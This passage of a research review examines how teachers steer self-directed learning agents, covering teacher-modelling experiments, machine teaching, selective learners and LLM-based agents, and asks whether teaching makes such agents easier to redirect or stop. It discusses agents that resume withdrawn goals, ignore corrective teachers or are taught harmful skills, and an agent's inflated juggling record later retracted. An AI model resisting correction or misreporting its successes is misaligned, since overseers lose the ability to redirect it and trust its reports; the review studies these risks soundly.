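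In all these studies, the learner or assistant tries to identify a goal whose meaning is already settled. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) lets the teacher change the reward function itself. In its example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The teacher guides the arm around the laptop and says "stay away". A language model compares this path with the shortest one and infers that the teacher meant the laptop. In a test with deliberately incomplete commands, the model recovered the intended meaning 76% of the time.

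The language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the command. While the system learns a reward function from the demonstrations, it randomly changes the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the reward, so that the reward doesn't depend on, say, the position of the table. A method that used the command without this penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations for similar results.

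For an agent that sets its own goals, such a reward function could serve as a success test. A demonstration would then help determine which outcomes count as success, as well as pick out a goal. A misinterpretation would also do more damage. If the language model interpreted "stay away" as referring to the table, the robot would learn to reward itself for the wrong behavior and get better at it with practice. Hwang and colleagues didn't test an agent that chooses its own goals, so we don't know how long such a mistake would last.

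Physical corrections are also unclear without words. In one test of *QuickLAP* (2025), adding language reduced the error in the learned reward from 0.102 to 0.044. A version that left the physical correction out of the calculation did just as well, but its language model received a description of the correction along with the words, so the result doesn't show that words alone are enough.

### What people leave unsaid

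Unlike the simulated pedagogical teacher, a person is unlikely to use only sentences that fit a single goal. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed people recorded robot tasks and asked them to write instructions that would get another person to do the same. As the tasks grew, people compressed their instructions more. They might write "I want the objects sorted by color" instead of naming each object and its bin.

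Xu and Wu then gave instructions of this sort to three current robot controllers, which turn camera images and a sentence into movements. The controllers did fairly well when they had to find an object from a description, such as "the bin on the left". They did much worse when an instruction left out part of the task or didn't break it into steps. Even when nothing was missing, the robots were more reliable when they received the steps one at a time, so a robot can fail for reasons other than not inferring the goal.

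Akelijiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRGBench*, tested controllers on instructions that refer to something mentioned earlier, such as "put one of them into the bin". With explicit instructions, the best controller succeeded on 46% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 30% when it had to work out what "them" meant, and to 17% when it had to reason further, for instance to find a cube whose colour had not been mentioned. A controller that used a separate vision-language model to plan its steps dropped only from 37% to 36% on the simpler references. Substituting a much stronger vision-language model did not eliminate the failures.

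Each of these instructions has one correct interpretation in its context, so a human listener would seldom need a clearer instruction. To be unambiguous to the robot, a teacher would have to know which inferences the robot can make. Xu and Wu asked people to write instructions for another person, and people may well be more explicit with a robot, particularly after seeing it fail.

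## Simulated teachers that must infer what the learner wants and sees

In the experiments so far, the teacher knew which goal each lesson was about. But an agent that sets its own goals may already be pursuing one when the teacher arrives, and a teacher who wants to help with it has to work out what it is. Knowing what the agent can perceive also helps, because there is little point in showing it what it can already see.

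Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a simulated teacher that infers what a learner wants and what it sees. The teacher watches the learner in a small world, then chooses a demonstration to help it in a larger one. The learner isn't autotelic, because the researchers assign its goal and write its policy by hand, but the teacher still has to infer a goal that someone else chose.

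### Four keys and four doors

Each world is a grid with four locked doors in different colours and a matching key for each. The learner wants to open one of the doors as quickly as possible. Some learners see only the 3 × 3 cells in front of them, some see 5 × 5 cells, and others see the whole grid. The four goals and three fields of view make twelve kinds of learner. All of them look for the key before the door, take the shortest path to anything they have located, and otherwise explore wherever they expect to learn most about the grid.

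The teacher begins with equal belief in all twelve kinds. As it watches the learner in a grid of 11 × 11 cells, it works out what each kind would have seen so far and how likely that kind would be to take the learner's next action. It then applies Bayes' rule to each combination of goal g and view v:

new belief in (g, v) ∝ old belief in (g, v) × P(action | g, v, what this learner would know).

The last term comes from the teacher's model of the learner's policy. Suppose only two kinds of learner remain, one that wants purple and one that wants yellow, and they are equally likely. If the first would turn left 80% of the time and the second 20%, a left turn raises the teacher's belief that the learner wants purple from 50% to 80%.

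The lesson takes place in a grid of 33 × 33 cells, divided into nine rooms. The teacher steers the learner along a route, as if by remote control, and the learner remembers what comes into view. The learner then returns to the start and acts alone. The utility of demonstration d for learner L is

u(d, L) = R(L | d) − c(d),

where R is the reward that the learner earns after the demonstration and c is the cost of giving it. Opening the right door earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and failure earns nothing. The cost is 0.6 for the longest demonstration and proportionally less for shorter ones. Because the teacher isn't sure which kind of learner it has, it simulates each kind and averages the results:

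expected utility of d = Σ b(g, v) × R(g, v | d) − c(d).

Here b(g, v) is the teacher's belief that the learner is of that kind, and the sum covers all twelve kinds. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest expected utility.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the teacher is 80% sure that the learner wants purple and otherwise believes it wants yellow. A short demonstration shows the purple key and door and costs 0.20. A long one shows both pairs and costs 0.35. A learner that has seen its own key and door will earn 0.85, and one that hasn't will earn 0.40. The expected utilities are

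short: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.56

long: 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50.

The teacher gives the short demonstration. If it were less than two-thirds sure of purple, the long one would be better.

### What a model of the learner is worth

Grislain and colleagues ran 100 trials for each kind of learner and tested two versions of the teacher. One had an exact copy of the learner's policy. The other assumed only that the learner was rational, meaning that it would explore at random until it knew where a key or door was, then go almost directly there. They compared these with five other teachers that did not use observations of the learner. The table gives the average utility after the teacher had watched a full episode, followed by the average after it had watched only ten actions.

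| Teacher | Learner sees 3 × 3 | Learner sees 5 × 5 | Learner sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an exact model of the learner | 0.64 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Assumes a rational learner | 0.54 / −0.03 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| Knows everything about the learner | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Picks the best demonstration for the average learner | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
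| Shows every key and door | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Guesses the kind of learner at random | 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Picks a demonstration at random | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

After a full episode, the teacher with the exact model was statistically indistinguishable from the all-knowing one for learners with limited sight. Teachers that ignored the individual learner did at most half as well.

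After ten actions, the teacher that assumed only that the learner was rational lost about 100%, 75% and 25% of its utility across the three fields of view. With a poor model of the learner and little evidence, it now did worse than the teacher that did not adapt and picked one demonstration for the average learner.

These differences depend heavily on the penalty for teaching. The teacher that shows every key and door always incurs the full penalty of 0.6, so its learners with the narrowest view must have earned about 0.88 before the penalty was subtracted. They learned what they needed, but the long lesson lowered the overall score. When Grislain and colleagues cut the maximum penalty to 0.1, showing everything worked nearly as well as modelling the learner, and with no penalty it matched the all-knowing teacher. Modelling the learner therefore mainly shortens the lesson. That matters to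 a person with limited time, but a program that teaches another program can often show everything.

### How the teacher misreads the learner

In one episode, a learner with a 3 × 3 view wanted the purple door but came close to the yellow key while exploring. The teacher that assumed rationality expected exploration to be aimless, so it concluded from the learner's purposeful movement that the learner wanted yellow and could see the whole grid. The teacher with the exact model recognised that a learner with full sight would have taken a different path to the yellow key. After ten actions, it was certain of the narrow view but still unsure of the goal, so it would have chosen a demonstration that worked well on average across all four goals.

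Watching the learner for longer helps the teacher, especially in inferring the goal, which becomes obvious once the learner picks up a key. The field of view is harder to infer. The teacher with the exact model identified it more than 90% of the time after watching about 60% of the episode. The teacher with the best approximate model needed to watch about 80% of the episode to reach about 80% accuracy.

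Sometimes no amount of watching is enough. Grislain and colleagues also simulated a toy like the one Gweon and colleagues gave to children, with 20 buttons of which three play music. A learner that knows there are three musical buttons can behave exactly like one that has no idea how many there are, which leaves the teacher with a belief of 0.5 in each. Showing three buttons costs 0.09 and showing all 20 costs 0.60. After the short lesson, the first learner will certainly press a musical button, but the second will still press at random and succeed 15% of the time. The expected utilities are

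three buttons: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.09 ≈ 0.49

all buttons: 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

The teacher makes the better bet, and the learner that needed the long lesson usually fails.

An agent's goals are harder to infer while it is still learning, because its actions also reflect its mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove limits on what an observer can infer from a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks towards zero. The observer can find out which action is best for this learner by predicting that it will repeat its latest choice, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function. A teacher might discover that the agent prefers the purple door and never find out whether the yellow one would be almost as good. If the learner errs in a known pattern, choosing better options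 more often, the observer can infer how much it values each option from how often it chooses it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's reward function stays the same, and Grislain and colleagues assume that its goal carries over from the small world to the large one. An autotelic agent may choose a new goal for every episode, so a teacher could infer the previous goal perfectly and still help with the wrong one.

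### Finding the cheapest lesson

The trade-off between results and cost comes from a field called machine teaching. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe its general problem as choosing training data D to minimise

teaching risk + η × teaching cost.

The risk measures how far a learner trained on D falls short of what the teacher wants, and η sets how much weight the effort of teaching gets. For example, suppose a learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below it are labelled "no" and the rest "yes". To locate the threshold within 0.001, the learner needs around 1,000 random examples, or about ten if it can choose which numbers to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

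Savings like this require the teacher to know how the learner learns. To teach an ordinary learner the rule y = 2x with a single example, the teacher can show it the point x = 1, y = 2. But some algorithms are designed to shrink their estimates towards zero, and a learner that halves its estimate would conclude from this point that y = x. To teach it y = 2x, the teacher would have to show it the false point x = 1, y = 4.

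How much harm a mistaken model of the learner does depends on what the teacher gets wrong. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher that chooses labelled examples for a learner sorting items into two classes. If the teacher's estimates of the learner's initial beliefs are at most 20% too high or too low, the learner's final error is at most 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times the teacher's target. But however slightly the teacher misjudges how fast the learner learns, there are tasks on which the learner ends up with an error rate of at least one half, no better than guessing. In the experiments, teaching failed mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop. Devidze and colleagues suggest basing that decision on the learner's measured progress instead of the teacher's prediction.

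*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) presents a machine teaching method in which the teacher selects both environments and types of feedback to convey a reward function. When queries are limited, demonstrations narrow down the possible functions most per query, but with unlimited data, comparisons between behaviours narrow them down furthest.

### Teachers that check as they go

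A teacher can correct its model of the learner by testing the learner during the lesson. The simulated teacher in *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) infers a student's misconceptions from wrong answers. A student who says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5 has probably applied the rule for adding fractions, so the teacher picks a multiplication problem that exposes the mistake. With simulated students, this teacher did almost as well as one that knew the misconception from the start, and better than one that stuck to an initial guess.

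A better diagnosis doesn't always improve learning, though. In Ross and Andreas's tests with people, their teacher identified the misconception 71% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, but people learned about equally well from both. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 made up for its weaker diagnoses by choosing examples that people find easy. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used people's test answers to update a model of what each person believed, and chose demonstrations accordingly. This reduced people's test errors, weighted by how serious they were, by 43% compared with a baseline.

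Adapting to a group can leave some learners behind. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) simulated a teacher that described target concepts to groups of 30 students. Each student was unable to observe five of the 15 features, and for 90% of each group these were the same five. As the teacher learned which features a group could observe, the average share of students who identified the target rose from 81% to 91%, but the number of lessons in which the whole group succeeded fell from 102 to 40 out of 300. With the experienced teacher, 99% of students in the majority identified the target, compared with only 14% of the others.

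Every student succeeded when students could also ask questions or when the teacher instead went on to announce the remaining features, but the lessons without questions took about 2.7 more steps on average. A single agent with many goals might pose a similar problem if its teacher learned to expect common goals and overlooked rare ones.

The learner can also help correct the teacher's model of it, as Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner did. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a robot learner applies machine teaching to its human teacher, choosing the statement that will most efficiently correct the person's idea of what the robot believes.

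Language models can learn to adapt their teaching to a student without an explicit model of that student. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a teacher rewarded when its explanation makes a student model more likely to produce the correct solution. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on students with hidden preferences, such as wanting a plan or a comparison of alternatives. The students were copies of a small language model that solved 36% of the chosen maths problems unaided. A filter blocked any explanation that didn't match the student's preference or gave away the answer, and the teacher's reward was the student's improvement.

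Students solved 48.6% of the problems after lessons from the untrained teacher. Training the teacher on students without preferences raised this to 52.0%, and training it on students with various preferences raised it to 69.0%. The average included three preferences that weren't in the teacher's training. However, a student that rejected an explanation gave a scripted reason, such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan," so the teacher had much less to infer than one that can only watch its learner move. The students' preferences also concerned how they were taught, and their goal was always to solve the problem.

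### Serving a goal or replacing it

Grislain and colleagues' teacher judges its success against the goal the learner already has. Its demonstrations show the learner where the keys and doors are, but they don't affect any of the four places where a partner can act on an autotelic agent. If the learner's goal was the purple door before the lesson, it has the same goal afterwards. To steer the learner, the teacher would have to get it to pursue a different door, or none.

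In machine teaching, by contrast, the teacher usually chooses the target. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes an attacker who sends carefully written emails to an adaptive spam filter to teach it to let certain spam through. An attacker with a better model of the filter can do this with less effort.

Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, studied a case between these two. The teacher's goal was to have a learner collect valuable objects, but the learner also preferred to avoid certain places. When the teacher ignored these preferences and demonstrated the route to the most valuable objects, learners that had them earned almost nothing. When the teacher knew the preferences, it didn't change them but could demonstrate a route to objects the learner would approach. A learner with few preferences then earned 7.20, close to the 8.00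 of a learner with none, while the one with the most preferences earned only 1.30. A teacher that didn't know the preferences and received no feedback could generally do no better than one that ignored them.

To move the learner further, a teacher would have to influence what the learner finds rewarding. Work such as *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) does this directly, designing the agent's rewards so that it adopts the behaviour the teacher wants. An autotelic agent generates its own rewards, so a teacher could use this approach only if the agent accepted extra rewards from the teacher or let the teacher change its success test.

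## Whether teaching makes a self-directed agent easier to steer

GANGSTR is the most teachable of the three autotelic agents in the roadmap. It immediately pursues any goal its teacher suggests, without weighing the suggestion against goals of its own. Sigaud and colleagues would prefer an agent that does weigh them, and they list this among the open research questions. They suggest that the agent's settings for this would amount to a kind of personality, and that it would also have to communicate with its teacher, presumably because the teacher couldn't otherwise tell a refusal from a failure.

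GANGSTR always complies and would accept its first suggestion as readily as its thousandth, so we can't use its compliance to judge whether teaching made it easier to steer. Testing that requires an agent that could do something other than what the teacher suggests.

### Four tests of steering

One way to test whether an agent can be steered is to suggest a goal that conflicts with one it values. Suppose an agent is improving quickly at stacking three blocks, and its teacher asks it to spread the blocks out instead, a skill it mastered long ago. The experimenter would record how often the agent agrees, how much progress it gives up, and how many times the teacher has to ask. None of the experiments with IMAGINE, DECSTR or GANGSTR ran this test. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent that may refine, modify or replace a task the user gives it, so conflicts could arise, but the paper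 doesn't report how often the agent replaced one.

A teacher could also try to withdraw a goal that the agent has already internalised. Once the agent was practising the goal alone, the teacher would ask it to stop, and the experimenter would measure how much the agent still practised it alone a day or a month later. Nobody tried this with the same three agents, and neither IMAGINE nor GANGSTR has a procedure for dropping a goal on request.

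An experimenter could test whether a teacher can correct a wrong success test by planting an error, such as accepting a wide gap as "next to", and letting the agent practise with it. The experimenter would then count the corrections the agent needs before both its judgement and its behaviour change. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, measured how often their agent misjudged its own success, but no teacher tried to correct those misjudgements.

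Finally, the teacher might be mistaken or malicious. A good defence would limit that teacher's influence without reducing a reliable teacher's, so an experiment needs both unreliable and reliable teachers. Nguyen and Oudeyer ran part of this test in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (2018, first appeared in 2012), with unhelpful teachers but no hostile ones.

All four tests need an untaught agent for comparison. Without one, an experimenter could show that an agent is easy to steer but not that teaching made it so.

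### A robot that chooses its teacher

Nguyen and Oudeyer simulated a single-joint robot arm that learns to throw a ball to different distances and heights and to put it down at different angles. Each movement has 14 parameters: seven accelerations and their durations. Putting the ball down is harder than throwing it because the arm must almost come to rest at the right angle.

The robot can ask three simulated teachers for demonstrations. One knows how to throw, and the other two are experts at placing. But the robot misreads one of the placing experts, taking two of the 14 numbers in each movement for their opposites. It can mimic a teacher by copying the movement with small variations, or emulate a teacher by adopting the demonstrated result as its goal and finding its own way to reach it. With these two options for each teacher, plus exploring alone, the robot has seven strategies.

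For each strategy and each region of possible results, the robot calculates

interest = average recent progress / cost.

To calculate interest, the robot divides its progress by 1 when it explores alone and by 2 when it learns from any teacher, so a teacher must produce twice as much progress to be equally interesting. The robot picks a goal and a strategy at random in 5% of episodes and favours the most interesting combinations in the rest.

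After 8,000 movements, this robot made smaller errors than robots that only explored alone or learned only from one teacher in one way. It rarely mimicked the teacher it misread, but it emulated that teacher about as often as it did the other placing expert, whose results were the same. It seldom asked the throwing expert about placing. As it learned more, it increasingly explored alone.

The robot judged teachers by what it gained from them, without anyone telling it who was reliable. It could also reject a teacher's movements and still use the results. The cost in the formula is a simple version of the personality that Sigaud and colleagues have in mind, since a designer could raise it to make the robot more independent or lower it to make the robot more teachable. But Nguyen and Oudeyer set the costs arbitrarily and didn't vary them. Their teachers only answered requests, so they never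 pressed the robot to give up a goal.

### When people choose to watch others

People make similar choices. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for an online treasure hunt and kept the data from 206. Each player had to reach one of three chests. Coloured barriers blocked some of the chests, and the player needed an amulet to pass each barrier. Only one wizard of the barrier's colour had the amulet, and a computer-controlled character knew which one. At every step, players could move or, for a smaller penalty, stand still and watch the other character take a step.

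The researchers compared people with a model that weighs the cost of watching against its likely benefit. A player who doesn't know the other character's goal considers each possibility i, with probability pᵢ, and estimates

cost of watching = Σ pᵢ × (points spent watching + cost of the player's own plan afterwards).

The player watches if it expects to lose fewer points that way than by going on alone. Suppose it would lose 40 points by going on alone. If the other character needs the same amulet, the player would lose four points watching to find the right wizard and another 24 completing its plan. If the other character doesn't, the player would lose three points finding this out and then 40 going on alone. When the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected loss from watching is 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 43 = 35.5 points, so the player should watch. When the chance of a shared need is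 only one in ten, the expected loss is 41.5 points, and the player should go on alone.

Across 54 versions of the game, the model's predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they actually watched. People spent an average of 77.4 points per game, and the model spent 76.7. A simulated player that kept watching until the other character stopped or met a wizard spent 86.0. When players needed a red amulet and the other character could only lead them to a blue one, most didn't watch at all.

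Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, extended the game in four experiments with 298 people after exclusions. Some players could choose between two characters. The model scored 0.89 for how long people watched, on a scale where 1 means exact agreement, and three simpler models scored no more than 0.21. The researchers fixed the model's settings in advance instead of fitting them to the data.

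In the last experiment, players knew that one character was an expert and the other a novice. On a map with few wizards, they preferred to watch the novice, because it stood close to a wizard and its next moves would soon show whether that wizard had the amulet. On a map with many wizards, they preferred the expert. Players were choosing the more informative character, even when it was the less knowledgeable one.

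These characters were pursuing their own treasure and weren't trying to teach. The 2026 paper leaves deliberate teaching as an open question, along with how people remember who has been trustworthy. No one asked the players to give up their chest for another, so the experiments show how people choose sources of information for a goal they already have.

### What selectivity protects

A selective learner wastes little time on an incompetent teacher, and it can find out for itself which subjects a teacher is weak in. Nguyen and Oudeyer's robot can also return to a teacher who has become more useful, because it bases its choices on recent progress and occasionally tries strategies at random.

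But the same rule can make it ignore a good teacher. If someone asks the arm to keep away from a glass, obeying may produce no progress on any of its goals, so the request scores no better than a useless demonstration. People in the treasure hunt likewise ignored a character whose goal was unrelated to theirs. That made sense in a game where only their own treasure counted, but a person who wants to redirect an agent will usually have a different goal from the agent's.

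The rule also gives little protection against a competent teacher with bad intentions. A clear demonstration of a harmful skill will produce fast progress and so attract the robot's interest.

Correcting an agent's success test is especially awkward if the agent rates teachers by how much it improves. Suppose an agent accepts blocks with a wide gap between them as "next to" each other, and a teacher shows it that only touching blocks count. The teacher's examples produce no improvement by the old test, and the agent's success rate falls under the stricter one. The agent could therefore give a low rating to a teacher who is right. To avoid this, it would need evidence about its teachers that doesn't depend on the disputed test.

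### Hints to a language model

In newer agents, a language model can take over much of what a teacher would do. LMA3, an agent that Colas and colleagues built in 2023, acts in a text-based simulated kitchen, where it has 25 steps per episode to pick up, cut and cook things. The 2023 version of ChatGPT describes up to ten goals that the agent achieved in each episode. The model also judges whether the agent succeeded and, after 4,000 episodes, starts to propose new goals that combine two to four known ones. It therefore influences both which goals the agent has and what counts as achieving them.

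Colas and colleagues compared agents with and without what they call human advice. In both cases, the prompt for describing achievements contained 11 examples written by people. Without advice, the examples named single actions, such as roasting a white onion. Agents given advice had more elaborate examples instead, such as using the oven for the second time or finding out whether there is anything on the keyholder.

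With the elaborate examples, the agents discovered a much wider variety of goals, around 9,000 different wordings in 10,000 episodes. More of these goals combined several actions, and slightly more used general words such as "ingredient". On 69 ordinary kitchen goals that the researchers chose for evaluation, the final success rates were about the same, at 0.98 with the advice and 0.99 without it.

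Writing eleven sentences takes little effort for such a large change in an agent's goals. However, the sentences stayed in the prompt throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone removed them. Some of the variety may also come from the wording, because a model that has seen elaborate descriptions will describe the same cooking more elaborately, and each new description counts as a goal. The advice clearly changed what the agent recorded as an achievement, but how much it changed the agent's behavior is less clear.

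The language model's judgement was also unreliable. In a check of 100 episodes against human labels, it missed 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of failures. With these error rates, if the agent really achieved a difficult goal in one attempt out of ten, the share of false successes among those it recorded would be

(0.9 × 0.09) / (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.91) ≈ 0.47.

For each goal, LMA3 keeps only the shortest series of actions that seemed to work. A short series that failed but was mistaken for a success can therefore replace a longer one that worked, and the paper describes no way for a teacher to reverse this.

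After training, Colas and colleagues corrected one kind of error: successes that the agents had failed to record. They searched each agent's stored attempts with a program that recognises the 69 evaluation goals without error, and found that the agents had already achieved nearly all of them. Adding the missing successes brought the success rates to 0.98 and 0.99, and was easy and took no further practice. The experiment didn't include the harder part of correcting a success test, which is removing attempts wrongly recorded as successes.

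### Choosing goals without a teacher

MAGELLAN, which Gaven and colleagues built, chooses goals by predicted learning progress and has no teacher. By the end of training, it picks a goal at random in 20% of episodes and otherwise in proportion to predicted progress. If a teacher added a goal for which the agent predicted no progress, that goal would be one of 25,000, and the agent would choose it about once in 125,000 episodes. A teacher would need some other way to get the agent to try a suggested goal.

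Gaven and colleagues also tested what happens when someone else changes the goals. At several points in training, they replaced the whole list with goals the agent had never seen. If the agent had been making progress on a difficult type of goal, it recognised similar goals on the new list and continued with them, learning about as fast as it did with an expert's grouping of goals. If it had not been making progress on anything, its predictions gave it no advantage.

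An agent can therefore adapt when its designers replace its goals. But this differs from asking an agent to give up a goal, because the old goals were no longer available for the agent to return to.

A rule based on learning progress could even undo a teacher's withdrawal of a goal, because MAGELLAN and DECSTR both return to skills they are forgetting. Suppose a teacher gets DECSTR to stop building stacks when its success rate is steady at 95%, which gives stacks a score of zero. If its success rate then drops to 75% for lack of practice, the score rises to (1 − 0.75) × 0.20 = 0.05, and DECSTR becomes more likely to build stacks again. To make the withdrawal last, a designer would have to remove stacks from its list of goals or otherwise block them.

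### Agents that choose their own tasks

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and can read and write files. When it chose its own tasks, it picked typical programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and several programs to check for prime or square numbers. It didn't explore its files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often reread the same ones. It also repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had done them.

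A user occasionally asked for more novel tasks, and the agent adjusted its choices in the next run. But it didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. The paper gives no counts. A designer could presumably make the effect last by saving all feedback automatically.

The agents in *Is this machine playing?* kept much better records. Thirteen copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. A file described them as curious and easily bored, but nobody gave them a task. Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agents lost everything except their files. They built towers, climbed hills and invented sports. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one agent checked its notes for the shapes it had already made and laid out a new one on the ground.

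The researchers then gave the agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never been on the island.

| Assigned goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
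| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

After 30 hours of choosing their own activities, most of the agents still worked well on someone else's goal. However, they received that goal at the start of a fresh session, so the researchers didn't test whether the agents would abandon a half-finished project for it.

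The researchers also edited the agents' notes. One agent had learned to make extra blocks by throwing the rock. When the researchers erased every mention of this, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed the same. Another agent wrongly believed that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that note was removed. These edits changed the agents' skills and beliefs, but the researchers didn't try to remove a goal. They could have tried this with the agent that drew figures, by erasing its records of the drawings and seeing whether it started drawing again.

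One agent recorded a marathon of 50 juggling cycles, but later noticed that the cycles were too short for real catches because it had been picking up the block again before the block flew. It cancelled the record and tried again with a stricter test for success. This single episode involved no teacher, but it shows that such an agent can revise a success test during its life.

### Reasons for optimism and for doubt

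The strongest reason for optimism is that these newer agents state their goals in ordinary language, so a person can read a goal, object to it and suggest another. But the person and the agent may use the same words and still judge success differently. For example, anyone who read the first juggling record would have believed that the agent had juggled.

Teaching can also take little effort. GANGSTR needed lessons in only a small fraction of its episodes, and 11 examples changed the goals that LMA3 recorded. But these lessons added goals or made them more elaborate. Getting an agent to stop pursuing a goal may take a different mechanism and more effort.

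Teaching may not make an agent easier to steer, partly because internalised goals persist after the teacher has gone. GANGSTR rehearses its teacher's suggestions alone, so a mistaken lesson could shape its practice for a long time. A defender could reply that lessons are supposed to last, and that a goal in a list or a text file is easy to delete. The edited notes support this, at least for skills. Deleting a goal is harder in an agent like IMAGINE, whose success test is a neural network, because a teacher would have to retrain the network.

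The other reason is that much of the obedience was there from the start. GANGSTR's designers programmed it to accept suggestions, and the language models had learned to follow instructions before they chose any tasks of their own. Neither case shows that teaching makes an agent more willing to change course. A built-in rule may be more dependable than a learned habit, but an agent that obeys everyone has no defence against a bad teacher. *Is this machine playing?* also warns that training agents to play could make them less likely to follow instructions, and recommends developing play alongside existing safety methods.

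A designer could combine the two approaches by having the agent always obey requests to stop, but weigh any suggestion to start something new. A hostile teacher could then interrupt useful work but couldn't easily get the agent to pursue a harmful goal. A selective agent also couldn't ignore a good teacher who told it to leave the glass alone.
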